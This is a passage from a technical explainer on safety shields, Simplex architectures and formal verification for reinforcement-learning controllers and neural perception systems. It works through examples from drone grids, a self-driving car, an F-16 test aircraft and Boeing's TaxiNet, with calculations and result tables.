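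The set of recoverable states in Simplex plays the same role as the safe cells on the drone grid. It is usually smaller, because a state counts as recoverable only if one particular controller can keep the system safe from there, while a grid cell is safe if at least one sequence of actions would keep the drone out of danger. But engineers don't have to search through every possible behaviour, which helps greatly when speeds and angles vary continuously.

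Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a motor-driven arm that balances a pendulum upright. A small neural network does the balancing, and a standard linear controller is the backup. A monitor combines the angles and speeds into an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover. When the index reaches 1, the backup takes over. The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. The monitor also switches to the backup if the network's output arrives late. When the researchers gave the pendulum a hard push, the network began to lose control of it, and the backup restored the balance.

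To guarantee safety, the monitor would need to predict the next state instead of checking the current one, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was tight and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but the safety of this version relies partly on those tests rather than on a theoretical guarantee.

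The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter jet that the US Air Force has modified to test new control software, including machine-learning pilots. According to the trade publication The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" proven in the late 1990s monitors over 200 limits to keep the aircraft safe.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler system, Guardrails, on the same aircraft in September 2024. Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to find out how much room the aircraft has left. It then blends the two sets of commands:

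command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup manoeuvre still works. The system therefore takes control from the pilot gradually, and only near a limit.

The system passed all 14 test points, during which a human pilot sometimes tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between those altitudes. In another, the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g. The commands stayed within the limit, but the measured force briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds with a delay. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, a point mass flying without wind, so the flights are useful evidence that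 the method tolerates some error in the model. They are less direct evidence that it works with AI pilots, which might fail in ways that a test pilot wouldn't think to try.

### What the guarantee assumes

The model has to be right, because the shield will let the drone fly into a crane if the model lists the crane's cell as empty. Probabilities can be wrong too, since someone usually has to estimate them. If a drone is blown off course in 5 of 100 trials, the obvious estimate is 5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With 500 of 10,000 trials, the interval narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%.

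The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assumes the worst probabilities within such intervals. They make the intervals wide enough to be 95% confident that every one contains the true probability. In simulated tasks, including versions of Pac-Man, shields that used simple estimates often broke the safety limit when data were scarce. The cautious shields kept to the limit, and earned more reward as the data grew and the intervals shrank. With too little data, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The proof is stronger evidence than the experiment, because the measured safety rates came from only 15 test episodes per training run.

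The method also has drawbacks outside a simulator. It needs samples of every action in every state, including actions that nobody would want to try with a real drone. Sampling also can't prove that an outcome never happens, so the engineer must either know which outcomes are possible or assume that each possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

Other researchers train a network to estimate danger instead of using a full model. In *ProSh* (2025), the formal guarantee depends on the network's accuracy, and the theory covers only environments without randomness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than checking one step at a time, with similar task performance.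 Both methods are easier to apply than a classical shield, but their safety checks depend on a learned component, which shields were meant to avoid.

Even an exact guarantee also doesn't protect against flaws in the underlying model. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied simplified versions of a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its designers use an MDP to compute a table of the best advice for every encounter, but the table is too big for current flight computers. Christensen and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table, checked it on every entry, and stored the correct advice for the entries it got wrong, which were at most 3% of the table in the best designs. The combined system therefore matches the table on every entry. But this guarantee doesn't cover the points between entries, where real aircraft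 also fly, and if the MDP misrepresents how aircraft move, the system will reproduce the resulting bad advice.

Perception also has to be correct. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception, using a learned component and a safety component that cooperate. Some shields also account for uncertain sensor readings.

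Finally, there has to be a safe action to switch to. If the drone starts in a dangerous cell, or a gust carries it into one, the shield has no safe action to choose. Designers then have to accept a higher risk or define a fallback, such as landing or taking the least dangerous action. Having several trusted controllers can make this rarer, although it doesn't help in a state from which none of them can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used several trusted controllers for a mobile robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Their system works out which states are recoverable in the current conditions and can switch between the trusted controllers during a recovery, so the learned controller can operate in a wider range of states. It kept the robot safe even when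 the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

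## How do rules work when the facts they need are uncertain?

The shields on the drone grid work only if the drone's cell is known. A car with a camera often has only a probability, such as 0.8, that something is in its way. The simplest solution is to treat any probability above 0.5 as an obstacle and any below it as clear road. A conventional shield can then work as before, but it treats a 45% chance of a pedestrian the same as a 1% chance.

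The probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues keep a network's estimates of the facts as probabilities and combine them with the rules and the policy in a single program.

### From obstacle probabilities to actions

Yang and colleagues write their rules in ProbLog, a language for probabilistic logic programs. The program for their car example has three parts:

1. The facts describe the surroundings. The line "0.8::obstc(front)" means that there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8. The probability is 0.2 for an obstacle on the left and 0.5 for one on the right.
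2. The policy appears as a list of five actions with their probabilities, exactly one of which happens.
3. The rules define safety. If the car accelerates with an obstacle ahead, it crashes with probability 0.9. The car is safe if it doesn't crash.

ProbLog considers every "possible world", meaning every combination of true and false for the uncertain facts. It treats the facts as independent unless a rule connects them. The world with obstacles ahead and on the right but none on the left therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability of any statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. For "safe", given that the car accelerates, that total is 0.28, as calculated earlier.

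Suppose also that steering towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking and doing nothing are always safe. The safety of the whole policy is the average over its actions, weighted by how often it chooses them:

P(safe | s) = 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.52.

The shield then replaces the policy π with

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P(safe | s),

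where s is the state and a is an action.

| Action | Original probability | Chance of being safe | Probability after shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The shield raises the policy's safety from 0.52 to about 0.68. Accelerating is still the most likely action, even though it has a 72% chance of ending in a crash. Blocking acceleration entirely, while keeping the relative probabilities of the other actions the same, would raise safety to 0.76.

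### What the reweighting guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that, according to the safety model, a shielded policy is never less safe than the original. The gain in safety equals the variance of the actions' safety under the original policy, divided by their average safety. In the example, this is 0.083 / 0.52, or about 0.16. The shield therefore helps most when some actions are much safer than others. If every action had a 0.28 chance of being safe, the shield would leave the policy unchanged.

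This is a weaker guarantee than the ε-threshold shields give on the drone grid, because those shields compare each action with a fixed limit, while a probabilistic logic shield only compares the available actions with each other. Chatterji and Acar (2024) extend the method to several learners at once in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They also note that it makes the policy safer only in expectation and doesn't guarantee safety at each step.

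A hard block is the special case in which the program gives an action no chance of being safe, so the action's new probability is zero. If no action has any chance of being safe, the formula divides by zero and the designer needs a fallback. Chatterji and Acar use a hard block in a game in which two hunters earn 5 each if both hunt a stag, while hunting a hare earns 2 whatever the other does. Their learners settled on hares without shields, but once a rule declared hares unsafe, both hunted stags from then on and earned 5 each. Whoever writes the rules decides what "safe" means, and here the rule left the policy only one action.

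The probabilistic shield improves on rounding when a danger is significant but less likely than not. If the probability of an obstacle ahead is 0.4, a rejecting shield that rounds treats the road as clear and leaves the policy's probability of accelerating at 0.50. The probabilistic shield lowers it to 0.46. This reduction is small given a 36% chance of a crash, so most of the improvement has to come from training.

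### Training through the shield

Because ProbLog programs are differentiable, the learning algorithm can pass corrections back through the shield to the policy network. Yang and colleagues combine two signals. One is the usual push towards actions that earn reward, calculated for the shielded policy. The other is a penalty of

−log P(safe | s),

in which the probability is that of the shielded policy. The penalty is zero for a completely safe policy and grows as safety falls. It is needed because the car sometimes gets away with a dangerous action, and the reward alone would encourage it to try again.

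Unlike a shield that rejects actions, the penalty also teaches the policy about actions it didn't take. The program calculates the safety of all five actions at every step, so the car can learn to accelerate less near obstacles without having to hit one.

In one of the experiments, a small safety penalty made the car safer, but a large one made it less safe than having no penalty. A normalised count of safety violations was 0.39 without the penalty, 0.17 with a penalty weight of 0.5, and 0.77 with a weight of 5.

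Yang and colleagues trained the obstacle detectors beforehand and then froze them, so their experiments don't show whether a policy and its detectors can safely learn together.

### Stars, ghosts and grass

They tested the method in three simulated tasks, each in two versions. In Stars, the learner collects stars on a grid without walking into fires. Pacman is similar, but the fires move. In Car Racing, the car has to follow a track without driving on the grass. They trained every system for 600,000 steps and repeated each run with five random seeds.

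The comparison included both unshielded PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and a rejecting shield that rounds its sensor readings. The table gives the total number of safety violations during training with imperfect sensors, scaled separately for each task.

| Task | No shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
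| Stars, random errors in moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The averages are 0.78 without a shield, 0.55 with the rejecting shield and 0.33 with the probabilistic one. The paper's summary gives reductions of 51% and 25%, which seem to be roughly the differences between such scores, not relative reductions. The probabilistic shield didn't reduce performance much, since its average reward was slightly higher than that of either alternative.

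Violations were still common in Pacman. The score of 0.65 with one ghost corresponds to about 4,500 violations during training, compared with about 6,400 without a shield.

These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but weak evidence that it succeeds by handling uncertain facts. When Yang and colleagues gave both shields perfect sensors, the rejecting shield averaged 0.58 and the probabilistic one 0.34, so the gap was about as large as with imperfect sensors. The imperfect sensors were also more than 99% accurate, although they were tested on only 100 images.

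Most of the gap comes from Car Racing, where the rules are incomplete. They take into account where the grass is and which way the car is turning, but not its speed, so a car can obey them and still slide off the track. Even with perfect sensors, the rejecting shield led to more violations than no shield. Yang and colleagues explain that when the sensors don't capture the whole danger, a learner has to be able to act a little unsafely to find out what works. The probabilistic shield allows this, but a car on a real road would need a better rule instead.

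### Looking further ahead

A rule that considers only the next step will let the learner walk into a dead end. The shield can look further ahead if the program also describes how the ghosts may move, but this soon becomes expensive. To answer questions quickly, ProbLog compiles a program into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of sums and products. Calculating a probability then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, which can be huge. These are the figures for Pacman:

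| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not reported |

Looking two steps ahead is clearly worthwhile, but evaluating four steps takes far too long for a car, and four steps may cover less than a second of driving.

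Ascari and colleagues avoid this problem with a learner that chooses among "options", behaviours that last for several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The probability that an option is safe is the product of its steps' safety probabilities, averaged over all the ways the option might unfold. For example, an option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe.

Calculating that average exactly would need a full model of the environment, so a separate network, called a safety critic, learns to estimate it from experience. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

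P(step is safe) × (estimate for the rest of the option),

where the second factor is 1 if the option has ended. If a step is 0.9 safe and the critic's estimate for the rest is 0.8, the target is 0.72. The one-step ProbLog program already provides the 0.9, so this needs no bigger circuit. The shield then reweights the options with the same formula as before.

Ascari and colleagues tested this in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, with ten seeds. On the larger map, the shortest route passes a school, where pedestrians block it in half of the runs. A military zone is always off limits, so the safe route is a long detour. With a critic trained in advance, the learner reached the goal with almost no violations. When the critic learned at the same time as the policy, the learner committed 87% fewer violations than with options and no shield, and 83% fewer than with a standard method that limits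 the average number of violations. This second version is the fairer comparison, because training in advance looks better partly due to extra experience that someone has to collect, including experience of dangerous options.

The one-step shield had few violations on this map, but its learner never reached the goal. The shield probably wasn't the cause, because a learner without one also failed when it had to choose single steps. The smaller map allows a better comparison because every method learned to reach the goal there. The learner on that map repeats its previous move 30% of the time regardless of the action it chooses, which is a crude form of inertia. Option shielding cut violations by 98% compared with the one-step shield if the critic was trained in advance, and by 75% if it wasn't.

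However, Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct, the sensors were noise-free and someone had already supplied the options. The critic in these tests therefore handled uncertainty about what would happen next, not about what was there. With a real camera, the product formula could go wrong because it treats the safety of each step as independent once the path is known. Suppose a car passes a roadside shape for five steps, with a 10% chance at each step that the shape is a pedestrian in danger. The formula gives the probability that the whole path is safe as 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. But if it is the same shape each time, it is either a pedestrian at every step or at none, so the right answer is closer to 0.9.

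The critic's errors are another problem. Ascari and colleagues prove that their formula has exactly one solution and that repeated exact calculation finds it, but a neural network only approximates that solution. *ProSh* has a similar weakness and suggests that later work could explore a safety margin that adapts as the critic improves.

### Does a shielded policy still learn the best behaviour?

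A shield changes the experience a policy learns from. Könighofer and colleagues write that algorithms that converge in an ordinary MDP also converge with a shield if the shield stays the same throughout. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that a learner behind a rejecting shield may learn a worse policy than it could have, even if the shield has perfect information.

Both statements are correct. Könighofer and colleagues describe the learning problem, which remains an MDP. If the policy proposes "east" in cell 2A of the drone grid and the shield sends "north", the substitution can be treated as part of the environment, in which choosing east in 2A moves the drone north. Yang and colleagues describe a mistake in how some algorithms solve that problem.

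The mistake affects policy-gradient algorithms, which give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities. After each attempt, the algorithm adds reward × (1 − π) to the score of the action taken and subtracts reward × π from each of the other scores, where π is the probability of the action whose score is changing. It first multiplies each change by a small step size. The calculation is valid only if π is the probability that the action actually occurs. When a shield is used, that is the shielded probability, but it is easy to use the original one instead.

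Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which costs 1, or route B, which costs 2. A shield always blocks route C. The policy starts with equal scores, so its original probabilities are one third each, and the robot really takes A half the time and B half the time. Costs count as negative rewards. The average changes in the scores are:

| Route | Update with original probabilities | Update with shielded probabilities |
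|---|---|---|
| A (cost 1) | 0 | +0.25 |
| B (cost 2) | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| C (blocked) | +0.50 | 0 |

With the shielded probabilities, the robot learns to take A every time. With the original probabilities, the score of the blocked route, C, rises because C is the only route that never leads to a penalty, until the policy proposes C almost every time. The robot still takes only A and B, and it settles at A two thirds of the time and B one third, where the penalties balance. Its average penalty is then 1.33, compared with 1 if it always took A.

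Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the shielded probabilities in the update. They conclude that their method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state, which excludes the uncertain detections the method was designed for. The proof also relies on a theorem that the update points in a direction that improves the policy, but with a neural network, following such updates doesn't always lead to the best policy. Chatterji and Acar, who adapted the method to algorithms that learn the value of each action, prove convergence when those values are represented by a table or a linear function and leave the question open for neural networks.

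Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied the same issue in a simple strategy game where many moves are illegal. A mask removes these moves before the policy chooses, as a pre-shield does. They prove that updating with the masked probabilities gives a correct policy gradient. On the largest map, this update took 18% of the training time to solve the task, while updating with the unmasked probabilities took 49% and changed the policy much more abruptly.

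But the wrong update still came close to the full score on that map, and reached or exceeded it on the smaller ones. One likely reason is that practical algorithms subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward. If the delivery robot subtracted its average reward of −1.5, the two columns of the table would be identical. The mistake then matters only insofar as the estimate is off or other parts of the algorithm also use the wrong probabilities. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found the masked update clearly better in the full game, which is much harder.

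When a shield replaces one action with another, the designer also has to decide which action to credit with the reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the shield's action. This is sensible for algorithms that learn the value of each action, because the reward followed from the action the shield chose. In a policy-gradient algorithm, it recreates the mismatch unless the update also uses the shielded system's probability of taking that action. The designer can instead credit the action the policy proposed and treat the shield as part of the environment.

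*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes this second approach. It proves that any algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges behind a safety filter, and that the learned policy, run with the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that never fails. The proof requires a fixed filter that prevents every failure and changes an action only when that action would lead out of the largest possible safe region. If the filter is too strict, the learned policy can only be as good as the best policy the filter allows, as with the drone that took a long detour when the shield permitted no risk.

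They tested the idea on a simulated car with two learned filters. One simulated a backup manoeuvre before allowing each action, and it had no violations during training in any of five runs on either task. The other relied on a network's estimate of danger and had some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter. Final rewards with both filters were at least as high as with those methods. Oh and colleagues call the belief that filters limit performance a misconception, and they name the paper by Yang and colleagues as one source of it. This seems a little unfair, because a faulty update can limit performance even when the filter is perfect.

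The requirement for a fixed shield rules out some attractive designs. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities while the learner explores and compute the shield from those estimates. This method doesn't need an accurate model at the start, but each new shield changes the problem the policy is being trained to solve. They list deciding when to recompute the shield as one of the challenges. The same difficulty would arise if a probabilistic logic shield's detectors kept learning along with the policy, because the shield's estimate of how likely an action is to be safe would change even when road conditions had not.

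Whichever update the designers use, they can't assume that the policy has learned to act safely without the mask or shield. When Huang and Ontañón trained with a mask and then removed it, the average score on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17, and the policy chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. The masked update never directly changes a blocked action's score, so it provides little training signal that the action is bad. The penalty in a probabilistic logic shield does provide that signal, but Yang and colleagues point out that training optimises the policy for use with the shield. Developers who test the policy with its shield therefore learn little about how it would behave without one.

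## Can the whole system be proved correct?

A proof can cover every situation in a stated set, whereas tests of a shielded policy cover only the situations that come up in them. Researchers already know how to prove useful things about each part of a hybrid system, but these proofs are hard to combine because they are about different kinds of object. A network verifier works out what a network can output for a range of inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from a recorded one. A model checker takes a list of states and transitions and explores everything that can happen over many steps. Probabilistic inference adds up the weights of all the combinations of facts that satisfy a rule, given one fixed probability for each fact.

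Suppose an engineer proves that the camera network's probability of a red light stays between 0.5 and 0.7 for every image close to a recorded one. Ordinary inference can't use this result, because it needs a single number for each fact. A probabilistic model checker can't use it either, because it requires the network's error rate, which the proof doesn't give. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods partly suffice for checking the neural and symbolic parts separately, but that some combinations need adjusted or entirely new methods.

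Researchers can get around the problem by extending a network verifier to cover the rules, replacing the network with its measured error rates so that a model checker can handle the system, or replacing the network with a simpler program.

### What network verifiers prove

Network verifiers usually check local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when each input value changes by at most a small amount ε. In a basic technique called interval bound propagation, the verifier starts with a range for each input value and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The network is robust if the lowest possible score of the right answer is higher than the highest possible score of any other answer.

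These ranges are often wider than necessary because the method ignores that many neurons depend on the same pixels. The best tools tighten the ranges and, if the result is still inconclusive, split the problem into smaller ones and try again.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

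That is impressive, but most of the properties proved are modest. Nobody can write a formula that specifies exactly which images contain a pedestrian, so for a vision network the verifier typically proves that small changes to an image don't change the answer. A human label is still needed to determine whether the original answer was right.

Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set of problems used networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, or two brightness steps in an ordinary image file, classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

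Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. One tool in the competition gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, partly because of a last-minute bug. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so a proof in a borderline case may not hold for the network as it runs. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

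### Carrying the ranges through a rule

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of verification to systems with probabilistic rules. In its main example, a car must brake if there is a red light or another car in front, and it always either brakes or accelerates. One network detects red lights and cars, and another chooses the action.

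The rule holds if the car brakes, or if it accelerates when there is neither a red light nor a car in front. If c, r and a are the probabilities of a car in front, a red light and accelerating, the probability that the rule holds is

P = (1 − a) + a(1 − c)(1 − r).

Suppose a verifier has shown that, for every image close to a recorded one, c is between 0.7 and 0.9, r is between 0.5 and 0.7, and a is between 0.2 and 0.4. Raising any of these three probabilities lowers P, so the lowest possible value of P is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.612, and the highest is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.83.

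A program that uses simple interval arithmetic gets bounds that are valid but slightly too wide. It calculates the range for braking, 0.6 to 0.8, separately from the range for the second term, which runs from 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006 to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. Adding the two gives a total of 0.606 to 0.86. The lower bound combines a 0.6 probability of braking with a 0.2 probability of accelerating, although the two must add up to 1.

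Manginas and colleagues count a decision as robust if P stays above 0.5, and both calculations prove that it does here. If P had to stay above 0.61, only the exact calculation would prove it.

Even the exact bounds may be pessimistic, because they assume a single image can push all three probabilities to their worst values at once. For example, a change that makes the car in front easier to see would hopefully also make the action network less likely to accelerate.

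### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

In the example it was obvious which end of each range to use. With a more complicated rule, raising one probability may make the rule more likely to hold in some circumstances and less likely in others. The rule's highest and lowest probabilities still occur when every input probability is at one end of its range, but in the worst case a program has to try every combination of ends. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. For each one, the program has to calculate the probability that the rule holds, which may mean adding up the probabilities of a huge number of possible worlds.

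Manginas and colleagues classify the problem as NP^#P-hard, meaning that it is at least as difficult as any problem in the class NP^#P. NP consists of search problems in which a proposed solution is easy to check. #P consists of counting problems, such as finding how many combinations of facts satisfy a rule. In an NP^#P problem, checking a proposed solution may itself require solving counting problems.

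Suppose, for example, that half of the facts are completely unknown, with ranges from 0 to 1, and the other half are fair coin flips. To find the upper bound, a program has to search for the values of the unknown facts that make the rule true for the most coin-flip outcomes, and it has to count those outcomes again for each set of values it tries.

A program can do most of the counting once, in advance, by compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit, as ProbLog does. It must still search over combinations of ends. *DPNL* (2026) makes the counting more manageable with a method that can stop early and still give certified bounds on the exact probability. Those bounds apply only to one set of network outputs, so they don't cover changes to the image.

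### Digits and dashcams

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search by giving up exact bounds. They attach the circuit to the networks' outputs, which produces a single graph of ordinary arithmetic operations. They then run an existing network verifier on the whole graph, using interval bound propagation. If the verifier certifies a case, the property holds, but it may fail to certify some cases where the property holds.

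The first test of the method used sums of handwritten digits. A network that recognises single digits with 98% accuracy supplies the probabilities, and the rules of addition turn them into a probability for each possible sum. The table shows the share of sums that could be certified when each pixel could change by up to 0.001. It compares the method with one that uses intervals for the network but calculates exact bounds through the rules.

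| Digits in the sum | Exact bounds through the rules | Intervals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

Most of the decline comes from having more digits to certify and has little to do with the rules. If the verifier could certify each digit independently about 95.2% of the time, it would certify about 91% of two-digit sums and 78% of five-digit sums. These figures nearly match the exact method's results. The looser bounds lowered the five-digit result by only another 1.6 percentage points.

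In return, the looser method is far faster. When pixels could change by up to 0.01, the method with exact bounds did not verify any five-digit sums in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone, without the addition.

The other test used real dashcam footage. Manginas and colleagues selected 3,143 frames in which the driving followed the rule, and trained a six-layer detection network and a six-layer action network on 80% of them. The networks were about 97% and 96% accurate on the remaining frames. Each verification took about 0.09 seconds.

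| Largest change to each pixel (ε) | Frames certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The 0% in the last row means that the bounds were too wide to prove anything, not that the system breaks the rule on every frame. To show a failure, someone would have to find an actual altered image for which P falls to 0.5 or below. Using tighter methods, like those of the leading competition tools, or training networks to be easy to verify would probably increase the number of certified frames. Manginas and colleagues suggest both as future work.

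The certified changes are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, and the largest change in the table is a quarter of that. The certificates show that the method can handle images of realistic size, but they don't cover rain on the lens or a change in the light.

The property also leaves out whether "red light" in the rule corresponds to a red light on the road. Suppose there is a red light, but the detection network gives both a red light and a car in front a probability of only 0.1, and the action network accelerates with probability 0.9. Then P = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83, so the system easily satisfies the property even though the car drives through the red light. The certificate shows only that the two networks remain consistent with each other under the rule.

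The 2026 version of the competition's standard format can express properties that involve several networks, which earlier versions couldn't. Every problem set in the main track is now available in the new version. This should help with hybrid systems, where a rule often refers to the outputs of more than one network.

### From one decision to a whole journey

A car makes many decisions on a journey, and each one changes what the camera sees next. Even if every decision is robust, a series of small mistakes could take the car off the road. A proof about this closed loop needs a model that includes both the policy and the environment.

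An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once the designer fixes the policy, the only remaining uncertainty is random, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain: a list of states with a probability for each transition. The transition probabilities are averages over the policy's actions:

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

For example, when the drone is in cell 3A, there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes it diagonally. If the policy flies it north with probability 0.8 and east with probability 0.2, the drone reaches 3B with probability 0.76, 4A with probability 0.19 and 4B with probability 0.05.

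PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, can then calculate the probability that the drone ever hits a building, or hits one within a given number of steps. For a limited number of steps, the calculation is like the one for a probabilistic shield, except that it averages over the actions the policy might choose instead of assuming the safest one. The result covers every path through the model, including very rare ones that a simulation would probably miss.

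*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts model checking with falsification, which searches for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

The number of states is the main obstacle. A model with ten variables that can each take ten values has ten billion states, and a camera image has many thousands of pixels, each of which is another variable. Nobody has a reliable model of which images a camera will produce at a given place in given weather, either.

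### Replacing the vision network with its error rates

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the images out of its model. It studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

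They divided the aircraft's position into five regions and its heading into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images supplied by Boeing and counted how often it mistook each position or heading for another. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
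| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

In the model, these probabilities replace the camera and the network. For example, when the aircraft is heading right, the controller receives "right" with probability 0.516 and acts on a wrong heading the rest of the time.

The first two steps are easy to follow by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. Combining the errors in position and heading, the controller correctly goes straight with probability 0.61, but turns right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. In this deliberately simple model, a wrong turn to the right puts the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the network's errors make the controller turn right again with probability 0.037, which takes the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The probability of this failure within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.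 (A double left turn is so unlikely that it hardly changes the total.)

PRISM does the same calculation for all the states and for longer periods. An analysis of 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The model contains only the network's error rates, so the same method would work for a network with billions of parameters.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image if the values of certain neurons match patterns associated with large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network's accuracy for heading was 76%, compared with 70% without the guard. The calculated probability of failure also fell. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. After too many rejections in a row, it stops the aircraft or switches to a safe mode. The model assumes that each new image is independent of the last, so the very low probability of stopping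 that it produces is probably too optimistic.

### What the substitution assumes

The proof depends on the accuracy of the error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in service, and that the mix of images doesn't change over time. The model also treats the network's errors at successive steps as independent once the aircraft's position and heading are known. But glare or a worn line marking may cause the same mistake at every step, which is much more dangerous than occasional mistakes in different directions.

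Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark, and found that the network's accuracy for heading was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line during two consecutive stretches of 20 steps each. They assumed that it started on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and assumed the worst about the remaining cases.

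| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

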